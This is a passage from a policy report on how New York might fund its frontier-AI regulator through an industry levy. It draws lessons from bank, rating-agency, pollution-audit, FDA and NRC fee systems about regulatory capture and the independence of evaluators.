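The office doesn't lose money in any of these cases, provided the remaining companies pay. That is the main advantage of dividing up a cost over charging a fixed percentage. If DFS charged every developer 0.002% of revenue, the office would lose two-thirds of its income when A left. The disadvantage of dividing up the cost is that each developer's bill depends on what its competitors do, and the last few companies left would pay for everything.

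Revenue still looks like the best basis for New York's fee, despite the problem with unrelated businesses. At a rate this low, errors in measuring revenue would change a developer's fee very little, and new developers would avoid a sudden $2 million charge in the year they pass the threshold. A small minimum payment would prevent a company like F from paying almost nothing for its supervision.

### What other regulators charge

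The rules for large levies elsewhere specify most of what section 1428(4) leaves open. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charges the national banks it supervises. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, charges companies under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and EU financial authorities charge the critical technology suppliers they oversee under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

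| Levy | What determines a company's share | Limits and exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | The bank's assets | No overall cap; poorly rated banks pay a surcharge |
| EU Digital Services Act | Number of users in the EU | Capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income |
| Ofcom, online safety | Worldwide revenue from the regulated services | Nothing below £250 million of such revenue, or below £10 million in the UK |
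| EU oversight of critical suppliers | Turnover | Minimum of €50,000 a year |
| RAISE Act | Not stated | Nothing below $500 million of revenue; no cap in the Act |

The OCC collects more than $1 billion a year from roughly 1,000 banks, or less than 0.01% of their assets. It charges a lower rate on each additional slice of assets, because examining a bank that is ten times larger doesn't take ten times as much work. Overseeing a larger AI developer probably doesn't take proportionally more work either. A developer with $400 billion in revenue may have no more frontier models than one with $4 billion, which is the best argument against dividing New York's costs purely by revenue.

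The OCC also charges more to banks that do badly in examinations, up to about double on the first $40 billion of assets. Troubled banks need more attention, so the surcharge reflects the OCC's higher costs and also gives banks a reason to improve. DIGIT couldn't copy this yet because it has no examinations to base a rating on.

The DSA caps each platform's fee based on its net income (profit after costs), so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. The other platforms then cover its share, up to their own caps. Meta complained about this. The flaw would be worse for AI, since a developer can have enormous revenue and still lose money by spending more on computing. New York would be wise to avoid any cap based on profit.

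Ofcom, whose first charging year is 2026–27, expected to need roughly 0.02% to 0.03% of each company's qualifying revenue, more than ten times the rate in the New York example. At 0.02%, the six invented developers would together pay $120 million a year, more than the UK spends on its AI Security Institute. Serious testing would therefore cost little relative to the industry's revenue. New York's office is small because the legislature gave it a small budget, and the developers could easily afford to fund a larger one.

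Of the laws on frontier models, only New York's and Illinois's charge developers for their supervision. Taxpayers fund it in California and the EU. Google pays the DSA fee for its search engine and YouTube, and it owes the DORA fee for its cloud business, which is a critical supplier to banks. Neither fee funds checks on whether Google's models could help someone make a weapon.

### Should the companies pay?

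Fairness is the most common reason for making AI developers pay. Under the polluter-pays principle, a company whose activities create a danger should bear the cost of controlling it, and New York's taxpayers didn't ask anyone to build frontier models. Everyone benefits from preventing a catastrophe, which is a reason for everyone to contribute, as they do for the police. But that reason is weaker for AI, because the police mostly protect people from strangers they can't identify beforehand, while DIGIT will have a list of the developers.

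A levy that covers a regulator's costs is only a mild version of the polluter-pays principle. A true pollution charge rises with the pollution, which gives the polluter a reason to stop. A careless developer and a careful one with the same revenue would pay New York the same amount, and neither could reduce its bill by making its models safer. Any change in the companies' behavior would have to come from the supervision that the levy funds.

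Supporters also expect an industry-funded budget to grow with the industry. Their best local example is DFS's virtual-currency unit. DFS asked for the power to charge virtual-currency companies so it could add talent to the unit, according to Orrick (2023). The unit did grow, though the levy was probably only one of the reasons.

But New York's levy depends on what the office spends, not on how much the industry earns. If AI revenue doubles and the appropriation stays at $10.4 million, each developer pays a smaller fraction of its revenue. The levy does make it politically easier to expand the office, because a legislator who votes for ten more AI specialists doesn't have to cut school spending to pay for them. The legislature still has to approve the spending, however. In 2026 it gave DIGIT about half of what Hochul had requested, even though it could expect developers to reimburse much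 of the money.

How much a regulator can pay its staff depends on civil service rules as well as on its funding. The OCC pays its examiners well both because federal law exempts it from the normal civil service scale and because banks fund it. The UK's AI Security Institute pays unusually high salaries out of taxes. DIGIT's staff work for New York State, and nothing in section 1428 exempts them from the state's pay rules. Fees could therefore let the office hire more people without letting it hire the specialists it most needs. New York would need a separate pay exemption for those specialists, and the levy would then help fund their higher salaries.

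The objection that fees would burden new entrants is the easiest to answer. New York charges nothing to a company with less than $500 million in revenue, and training a frontier model costs far more than any share in the example. The concern becomes more serious if many states copy New York. Ten states with $12 million offices and equal shares would charge F $20 million a year, or 2% of its revenue, mostly for ten offices to review the same documents. A revenue formula would lower F's total to $200,000, but the offices would still duplicate each other's work. States could reduce that duplication by sharing one technical team and dividing its cost, as they already share systems for supervising mortgage lenders.

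Fee funding can also weaken legislative control, which is a more fundamental problem. An agency that collects its own money doesn't have to justify itself to lawmakers each year, so they lose their simplest way of restraining it. The OCC sets its own budget and fees without an annual vote in Congress, which also lets it keep working when the federal government shuts down. New York has given up little control because DIGIT needs an appropriation every year, but DIGIT gains little independence for the same reason. A developer that wants a weaker office can still lobby the legislature to cut its budget, and the cut would also reduce the developer's own bill. The developer wouldn't have that direct financial reason to lobby if taxpayers paid, although saving $1 million or so matters much less than avoiding strict supervision.

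### What courts allow

Companies have challenged regulatory charges on two main grounds. Some say the legislature gave away too much of its power over money. Others accept that the agency may charge them but say it calculated the charge or spent the money unlawfully.

The US Supreme Court dealt with the first kind of argument in *CFPB v. CFSA* in May 2024. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal maximum, without asking Congress each year. A trade group for payday lenders said this violated the constitutional rule that federal money must come from an appropriation. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that an appropriation only has to be a law that identifies a source of public money and authorizes spending for stated purposes, and that it needn't expire after a year.

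Congress could therefore give a federal AI regulator permanent funding. It could also take that funding away, and in July 2025 it cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half. New York's constitution requires the state to make payments within two years of the appropriation, so a permanent budget for DIGIT would need a constitutional amendment.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025, is closer to the RAISE Act levy. Telephone companies must pay into a federal fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The law sets no rate or dollar limit, and by 2025 the Federal Communications Commission was charging about 36% of the companies' interstate and international telecommunications revenue. The challengers said Congress had in effect handed over its taxing power. The Court upheld the system 6–3. The statute told the commission to raise an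 amount "sufficient" for defined purposes, and the majority read that as both a minimum and a maximum, so the commission may not collect more than those purposes require.

The RAISE Act levy would probably pass this test, since DFS can collect only what it costs to administer one article of one law, a tighter limit than the one the Court accepted. But the decision concerns the powers of Congress, and New York's courts apply the state constitution. They could find the decision persuasive but wouldn't have to follow it.

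The EU's General Court ruled on the second kind of argument on 10 September 2025, in challenges by Meta and TikTok to their DSA fees for 2023. The Commission had calculated each platform's share using its own method for estimating user numbers, which it set out in the individual decisions demanding payment. The court annulled those decisions. It held that the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a type of general regulation that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

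The companies still owed the fee, because the court kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments became final so that the Commission could adopt the method properly. DFS's formula will also determine each company's share. If DFS puts a revenue formula into its invoices without first adopting a regulation, it will invite much the same challenge. Publishing a draft and asking for comments would take a few months, less time than a lawsuit.

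New York courts distinguish a regulatory fee from a tax. The village of Roslyn Harbor charged a synagogue for the cost of handling its zoning application, including the village's legal expenses, and in 1976 the state's highest court ruled for the synagogue. The court held that such fees must be reasonably necessary to the regulation, and it objected that the village could pass on its costs with no real limit. The RAISE Act levy is easier to defend because the state legislature, which has the power to tax, authorized it directly. But a developer charged an excessive share of DFS's rent could still cite the case.

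New York has long used its levy on insurers to fund some work that other agencies do, including fire prevention and public health programs. In *New York Insurance Association v. State of New York*, which reached a state appeals court in 2016, insurers and their trade groups argued that this turned a charge for regulation into an unlawful tax. The lawsuit did not end the practice. Section 206 helps the state because it defines the cost of regulating insurers to include any expense that the state could charge them in the 2009–10 fiscal year.

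The wording of section 1428(4) is better for AI developers, because it has no clause that brings in older or unrelated programs. A later budget law could add one in a sentence, and any legislature short of money will be tempted to do so because the levy costs voters nothing.

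## What happens when firms pay a regulator they can choose?

American banks can choose their regulator. A bank gets its charter, the license to operate, from either a state or the federal government, and the charter largely determines which agency examines the bank and collects its fees. If the bank switches charters, its fees go to a different agency, so agencies have a reason to be lenient even if nobody lobbies or bribes them.

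### The cost of being strict

Suppose a supervisor's only income is the fees of the firms it oversees. Firm i pays a fee fᵢ, and the probability that it leaves within a year is pᵢ(s), where s is the supervisor's strictness. The stricter the supervisor, the likelier each firm is to leave. Expected income is the sum, over all firms, of

fᵢ × (1 − pᵢ(s)).

Becoming stricter therefore costs the supervisor, on average, each firm's fee multiplied by the rise in that firm's chance of leaving.

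Suppose a supervisor collects $100 million a year in fees, and a stricter policy makes every firm 5 percentage points more likely to leave. If 1,000 firms pay $100,000 each, the supervisor should expect to lose about 50 firms and $5 million. If one large firm pays $40 million and 600 small firms pay $100,000 each, the expected loss is still $5 million, but it is much less predictable. If firms decide independently, the supervisor of 1,000 equal firms will almost always lose between $3 million and $7 million, which it can plan for. The supervisor that relies on the large firm will probably lose only about $3 million, but it has a 1 in 20 chance of losing about $43 million and having to dismiss much of its staff.

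The giant has a bigger advantage when the supervisor decides about one company at a time, as supervisors mostly do. If an enforcement order makes a company 5 percentage points more likely to leave, it costs the supervisor an average of $5,000 in income when the company is a small firm and $2 million when it is the giant. A supervisor willing to give up $100,000 of income to see a problem fixed would issue the order to the small firm but not to the giant.

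A supervisor that loses a firm no longer has to examine it, so it loses only the fee minus the cost of that work. That may be close to nothing for a small firm, but a very large firm often pays far more than its own examinations cost. However, a very large firm's failure does more damage, and a supervisor that let it happen may lose its reputation. But the fee disappears within a year, while the failure may come after the officials responsible have retired. If a firm has nowhere else to go, strictness doesn't make it more likely to leave, so the supervisor can be strict without risking the fee.

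### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989, after hundreds of savings and loan associations had failed. The OTS, part of the Treasury, chartered and supervised thrifts, which are banks that mostly make home loans. Fees from the thrifts paid for nearly all of its work.

In March 2007, Countrywide Financial, then the largest US mortgage lender, chose OTS as its regulator. Until then, the OCC had supervised its bank and the Federal Reserve its parent company. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) explains the move using the official inquiry into the financial crisis. The OCC had begun to look harder at Countrywide's property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve disliked its "option ARMs", mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed, so that the debt grew. The Washington Post reported in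 2008 that OTS had courted the company by presenting itself as a less antagonistic regulator.

Countrywide was in serious trouble within months, and in January 2008 it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. OTS wasn't to blame for much of this, since Countrywide had made most of its bad loans before the switch. But the case supports the model's main assumption, that a big firm may leave when its supervisors become stricter. It also shows that a regulator that depends on fees won't always give in to this pressure, because the OCC was funded by fees too and lost Countrywide's.

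OTS's largest thrift was Washington Mutual, which had more than $300 billion in assets and 2,300 branches. From 2003 to 2008 it supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's fee income, or roughly $30 million a year. By the arithmetic above, an order that made Washington Mutual 5 percentage points more likely to leave would have cost OTS an average of about $1.5 million a year in fees, and losing the bank would have meant deep cuts at the agency.

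The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, based on more than two years of investigation and over 150 interviews and depositions, uses Washington Mutual as its main example of failed supervision. It reports that OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, in areas such as lending, appraisals and risk management. Each time, the bank promised to fix them and did not. OTS took no enforcement action to make it do so until the bank had begun to lose billions of dollars.

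The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) who were "frustrated and demoralized" because they couldn't stop unsafe practices, and managers who were reluctant to use formal enforcement even after years of serious deficiencies. It also concluded that OTS treated banks as constituents. The agency's director, John Reich, had called Washington Mutual his "largest constituent". In July 2008 Reich wrote to the bank's chief executive that outsiders would probably be surprised that OTS had not yet made the bank sign even an informal agreement to improve. The bank signed one in September, less than three weeks before it failed.

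A second agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), insured Washington Mutual's $188 billion in deposits and wanted tougher treatment of the bank. OTS resisted and at times obstructed the FDIC's examiners. OTS would lose fees if the bank changed regulators, whereas the FDIC would have to repay depositors if it failed. Agarwal and colleagues note that the failure would have used up the entire insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase hadn't bought the bank.

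The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) describes the agency's conduct as regulatory capture. The case is less clear under Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition, which requires action by the industry itself. Washington Mutual could have switched regulators, and a regulator may give way to that possibility even if the bank never threatens to leave, so investigators would have no letter or meeting to find. Fees also weren't the only possible cause of OTS's inaction. The bank was profitable until 2007, and OTS's managers took its profits as a reason not to intervene. The Federal Reserve, which doesn't depend on fees from banks, was also slow to restrain risky mortgages.

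Washington Mutual failed on 25 September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. IndyMac, another large thrift supervised by the OTS, had failed in July. In May, an OTS regional director had let IndyMac count $18 million it had just received as though the money had arrived in March, which kept the thrift officially "well capitalized" for a little longer.

OTS's leniency may have protected its fees for a few years, but it eventually led Congress to abolish the agency in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Most of its work passed to the OCC in July 2011. Three months earlier, Senate investigators had urged the OCC to dismantle OTS completely, HousingWire reported. Agarwal and colleagues add that many small banks reportedly responded to the merger by switching from federal to state charters.

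### Examiners who take turns

One agency's failure can't show how much choice and fees matter in general. Comparing banks under lenient and strict regulators isn't enough either, because risky banks may seek out lenient ones. A study by Agarwal and colleagues, published in its final form in 2014, avoids this problem by using a rule that prevented banks from choosing their examiner.

Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months regardless of the bank's condition. The federal examiner comes from the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. Both examiners apply the same rules and give the bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure), which affects the bank's deposit insurance premiums, among other things. The main comparison covers 6,626 banks and about 45,000 examinations between 1996 and 2010. Each bank is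 compared with itself, so lasting differences between banks can't explain the result.

The federal examiners were stricter, rating the same bank about 0.1 points worse on average than state examiners did. Because ratings rarely change, that gap was about a third of the usual variation in a single bank's rating. Federal examiners made 62% of the 5,946 downgrades in the data, and 69% of the downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades.

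The banks reported more bad loans, slightly lower profits and a little more capital when it was the federal examiners' turn. Some started adjusting their books two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests they expected harsher treatment. Their lending didn't slow measurably.

Leniency seems to have done harm, since more banks failed in states where the gap between federal and state ratings was wider. For an individual bank, a gap one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40% higher chance of later falling into serious trouble, after allowing for its earlier ratings. Agarwal and colleagues do not call this causal, because nobody assigned lenient regulators to states at random. They also found that states with more lenient supervisors attracted more new banks, as one would expect if banks shop for regulators.

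State supervisors objected to the study. Their association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers comments on an early draft, and state regulators complained that two of the four authors worked for Federal Reserve banks, one side of the comparison. That is a fair reason to check the work carefully, but a biased researcher couldn't have chosen which examiner visited which bank, and the examiners set the ratings.

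### Was it the fees?

State banking departments charge banks for supervision, while the FDIC and the Federal Reserve don't charge for these examinations. The study doesn't show whether fees made the state examiners lenient, because state and federal regulators differ in many other ways and its data don't include the fees that individual banks paid.

The researchers used bank size as a proxy for fees, because larger banks pay more. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 30% wider for banks one standard deviation larger, as the model predicts. But other explanations predict the same result. A larger bank employs more local people, is harder to understand, and can leave more easily, since changing a charter costs about the same whatever the bank's size. Also, in some states the fees may go into the state's general fund instead of to the supervisor.

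The best-supported explanation was concern for the local economy. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, its examiners were about 50% more lenient relative to the federal ones. Weak skills also mattered. States that had more experienced examiners or spent more on training them were stricter. The revolving door between regulators and banks did not appear to make examiners lenient. If anything, states whose examiners often moved to jobs in finance were stricter, perhaps because those examiners were better at their work.

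Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, predict that a regulator with a tight budget will be more lenient with firms that pay it more. They tested this using differences in US banks' fees that didn't simply reflect the banks' own condition, and found that banks paying higher fees were supervised more leniently.

This paper comes closer to isolating the effect of fees than the rotation study does, because it can compare banks that have the same regulator but pay it different amounts. Its evidence is weaker, however. A CV of Kisin's hosted by the FDIC lists the paper as under revision for *Management Science*, but it doesn't seem to have been published there. The result also doesn't show that banks have to threaten to leave for fees to influence a regulator. When a fee depends on a bank's size, a regulator can lose income just by making the bank shrink.

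The two studies make it likely that regulators of the same industry differ a good deal in strictness, and fairly plausible that fees account for some of the difference, but they give no reliable estimate of how much. The rotating banks were also small, typically with around $100 million in assets, and most were in good health, whereas a developer that pays a sixth of an AI regulator's budget is more like Washington Mutual.

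### Checkers that the checked company hires

A private checker depends on its clients even more directly than a bank regulator does, because clients can drop it without changing their legal status.

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. Then Moody's began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, and in 1974 Standard & Poor's did the same. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds in those years. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match. The timing strongly suggests that the new source of income caused the rise, although a small rise in average ratings doesn't prove that either agency was wrong before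 or after.

The problem became much worse with mortgage-backed securities, which bundle thousands of home loans. A few large banks arranged most of the deals, so each bank brought the agencies a lot of business. A bank could also ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire whichever was most favorable. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Some of the mistaken ratings were honest errors, since the agencies had little experience of house prices falling across the whole country at once.

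The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a scheme that began in 1996, polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed official approval, could audit only a limited number of factories, and could not audit the same one for more than three years in a row. But the factory still chose the auditor and negotiated the fee.

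Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the 233 in the treatment group, the experiment changed several things:

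- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover a proper audit;
- technicians revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the technicians'.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the real figure was 59%. A suspiciously large number of their readings fell just below the limit. In the treatment group, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The auditors' personal dishonesty can't have been the main problem, because those who worked for both groups at the same time were more truthful about the factories that hadn't chosen them.

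Factories in the treatment group then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the control group. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear punishment once the regulator knew how much they polluted. This is unusually good evidence that honest checking changes what companies do as well as what they report.

Every treated factory got the whole package of changes, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeated measurements, or vice versa. The experiment does show that eligibility rules for auditors are a poor substitute for changing whom they have to please.

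### Can an AI developer choose its supervisor?

Moving out of New York would do little to help an AI developer escape DIGIT. The RAISE Act applies to companies that develop, deploy or operate frontier models in the state, wherever their offices are, so the developer would also have to give up its New York customers, including much of Wall Street. A bank can change regulators more easily. JPMorgan Chase exchanged its New York charter for a national one in 2004 without having to close a branch, and the state's banking department, which later became part of DFS, lost its largest bank.

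A developer could still withhold some products. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new multimodal model in the European Union because of uncertainty about regulation there. But a company that kept its newest model out of New York would remain under DIGIT's supervision as long as it operated an older frontier model there. Moving between EU countries would help a developer even less, because the AI Act gives the European Commission the exclusive power to supervise developers of general-purpose models. Under EU privacy law, by contrast, a company deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main European office, which has made Ireland's regulator the lead one for several large American technology companies.

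If DIGIT recognizes a federal system for reporting incidents, developers will presumably follow whichever rules are less demanding. How lenient those rules can be depends on how strictly DIGIT judges whether the federal system is equivalent to its own. But DIGIT's income wouldn't fall even if every developer chose the federal system.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed competing private regulators, which would give developers much more choice. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), the published version of their proposal, they expect these regulators to work worldwide under licenses from many governments, which could agree to recognize one another's standards. A developer could then move its fees from one regulator to another, as Countrywide did.

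AI developers have a better chance of changing their supervisor together than separately. They can all lobby Congress for a law like the draft Great American AI Act, which no single company could secure alone. Such a law could make a federal body their main supervisor, even if New York objected.

In the model, firms left independently, so a supervisor with many firms could count on keeping most of them. A federal override would remove them all at once. DIGIT would lose both its levy and its purpose, and its officials know that complaints about harsh state rules are the usual argument for an override. That might make them reluctant to be strict, even though no developer can leave by itself. It could also make them stricter, because if a state office ignored a serious incident, Congress could easily argue that states can't do the job.

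Developers' real choice is which evaluator to hire. The companies in September's accord will each pick their own auditor, as will large developers in Illinois from 2028.

Illinois doesn't let the audit fee depend on the result, but a developer can still consider the result when deciding whether to renew the auditor's contract. Suppose an audit company has four developers as clients, each paying $3 million a year, and a critical report makes the developer concerned 20 percentage points more likely to hire someone else. Writing that report costs the auditor $600,000 a year on average, or 5% of its income, and may also worry the other three clients. Most auditors in Gujarat reported what the factories wanted, even though they also worked under formal safeguards.

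AI evaluators may do better. Many went into the field because they worry about dangerous models, and their reputations depend on finding problems. Some, such as METR, have had a policy of not taking payment from developers for their evaluations, though METR has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

Evaluators that take no fee, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, still need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. A developer that found one of them too critical could give early access to another tester next time and still truthfully say that outside experts had examined its model. Losing access can be as bad for an evaluator as losing a client, because without access it has nothing to test.

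Checking an AI evaluator's work is also harder than checking a factory audit was in Gujarat. There, a technician with a probe could return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again. Rechecking a model evaluation requires the same version of the model, the same tools and safeguards, and enough computing power to repeat the tests, and the developer controls most of these. If a lenient evaluator ran too few tests, or underestimated the model's abilities by giving it poor tools, officials might not notice from the report.

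## What happens when firms pay a regulator they cannot leave?

A drug company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medicine in the United States. If it finds the FDA too strict, it cannot switch to another agency and pay its fees there, as an American bank can. The FDA can therefore turn down an application without losing a payer.

Companies can still influence a regulator they cannot leave. They can bargain over what it promises in return for their money, push for short deadlines, or ask the legislature to let the fee law expire. They may also know so much more than the regulator that it has to rely on them, whoever pays. The FDA is the best case for studying the effects of bargaining and deadlines, because companies have long paid for most of its drug reviews and researchers have tracked what happened to the drugs afterwards.

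### How drug companies pay the FDA

In the 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug, and companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, wanted faster decisions. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), companies would pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA would try to meet deadlines.

In the fiscal year that began in October 2026, a drug company pays the FDA $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data and half as much for one without, according to the agency's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The company also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product, up to five per application. A small business can have the fee waived for its first application, and drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt from the application fee.

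The FDA pools its application fees and can spend them on any permitted part of drug review, so it denies in its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* that they are fees for service. Annual product fees, which are closer to a levy, are meant to bring in 80% of fee revenue. In 2025, fees covered $1.36 billion (77%) of the $1.76 billion the FDA spent on reviewing drugs, and taxpayers covered the rest. Fees on drugs, medical devices and other products supply about half of the FDA's total budget, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*.

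The FDA earns almost nothing extra by approving more drugs, even though only approved products owe the annual fee. Companies pay the application fee when they apply, whatever the FDA later decides. Each year the FDA calculates a revenue target using a formula in the law, then sets the fees to meet it. About 2,800 products paid the annual fee in 2025. If the FDA approved 28 more, each product's fee would fall by about 1% and the agency's income would stay roughly the same.

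Congress also tried to keep fees from completely replacing tax money. The FDA may collect and spend the fees only if its tax funding stays above the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. For drug review, that minimum was $288 million in 2025, only 16% of the program's cost. Congress could therefore make the FDA considerably more dependent on company fees without breaking this rule.

### Negotiating with the companies that pay

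Drug companies help write the targets by which Congress judges the FDA. PDUFA expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and the industry negotiate both the fees and a set of "performance goals" (Holland & Knight, 2026). They record the goals in a commitment letter for Congress. The best-known goal is to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, but Congress can hold a poor record against it at the next renewal.

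Drug companies, which pay fees to the FDA, get far more of its time than anyone else does. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists 57 negotiating sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three meetings with patients, consumer advocates and other outsiders. The count somewhat overstates the gap, because many of the 57 were small groups discussing different subjects on the same day. But the FDA negotiated the text only with the companies and consulted the outsiders about it.

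Some of that text concerned the safety of the companies' own products. At a meeting on 28 January, officials and industry representatives agreed on wording for the FDA's monitoring of drugs already on sale and, in principle, on the resources for it, according to minutes from the FDA (2026). The companies' requests may have been reasonable, but few people would want a company to help decide how much a regulator spends on monitoring the safety of its products.

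Industry can change the FDA's position in these talks. The agency had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that ran a drug's first human trials overseas. By April 2026, the industry had turned this into a fee cut of about $2 million for companies that ran such trials in the United States (BioCentury, *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy*, 2026). That dispute was about where companies do their research, so it is weak evidence of whether they could bargain down a safety standard. The companies also may not have gotten everything they wanted, since the proposed terms include a new fee for seeking approval to sell a rare-disease drug for a common disease.

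The technical talks ended in May (American Action Forum, *PDUFA VIII*). The FDA published the proposed letter for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 on 14 August and took comments until 16 October (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). Congress must now pass a new law before the current one expires on 30 September 2027.

If Congress missed that date, the FDA would lose the right to collect most of the program's money. At the end of fiscal year 2025 it had enough in reserve for about eleven and a half weeks. In 2022 the president signed the renewal on the last possible day. An agency that may have to lay off thousands of reviewers has good reason to stay on friendly terms with anyone who could delay the bill.

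The industry would suffer too, because its applications would wait much longer for review. BIO, one of the trade associations that negotiated the deal, has promised to work with Congress to renew the law on time. Companies have more to gain from good terms than from an FDA without money, so the threat of letting the law lapse is probably weaker than it looks.

### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

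The average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs under PDUFA had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons had led to the loss of 56,000 years at most. On those figures, the public gained overall, even if faster reviews let through some unsafe drugs.

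The deadlines could still have made some decisions worse. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in their data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted the mistakes, replied that the FDA's own records had errors too, and stood by the conclusion. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so a few errors could change the result a good deal.

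*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) used more data, first looking at when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under PDUFA, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, just before the deadline, as in the fourth. By the eighth month its chances had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such surge before PDUFA. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten in 1997, the surge moved too, which is hard to explain by anything other than the deadline.

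The safety findings are more open to dispute. Among drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later getting a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The comparison allowed for factors including the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers run short of time at the end, when they should be working out the label and how to manage the drug's risks. A rushed review could therefore do harm even if the drug deserved approval, because doctors would get poorer warnings.

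FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disagreed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they said that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors and contained several clear data errors. When they corrected these problems, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. They were defending their own agency, but anyone can check whether the data errors are real.

The most worrying confounding factor is how hard a drug is to review. If reviewers can decide on an easy drug in five months but argue over a hard one until the last week, approvals near the deadline will have more problems even if nobody hurries. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) has evidence that fits both explanations, hurry and difficulty. Among 222 new treatments approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. But treatments reviewed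 in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. So speed alone can't be the problem, and the fastest reviews were probably of the easiest drugs.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied dates unrelated to user fees. Around the world, drug approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times are associated with significantly more hospitalizations and deaths. These dates don't affect how difficult a drug is to review, so this is better evidence that hurrying does harm, though officials might still leave hard cases until last.

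Regulators also hurry before holidays, when no fee is at stake, apparently because they want to finish pending work. This makes the companies' money look less important, since a tax-funded FDA with the same ten-month target might have made the same mistakes. The fees matter mainly because they gave companies a say in setting the target. Even that influence falls short of capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, since many patients wanted speed as much as the companies did.

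### The nuclear regulator has the opposite reputation

Companies that want to build reactors cannot avoid the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and they complain that it is slow and expensive. The law requires it to recover nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, except for a list of excluded activities. The NRC reports a 2026 budget of $971.5 million and, based on the budget request, exclusions of $152.1 million. That leaves companies to pay about $819 million, or 84% of the budget. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* divides this into $188 million in charges for particular services and $631 million in annual fees.

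The NRC charges applicants a standard rate of $337 for each hour its staff spend on an application. A review that took 100,000 hours would cost $33.7 million, and until recently the applicant couldn't be sure of the total beforehand. An introductory meeting is free, but the NRC must start charging once the discussion becomes technical, so a start-up with an unusual design has to pay to find out what the regulator thinks of it. That discourages early conversations, which might save both sides from a bad application.

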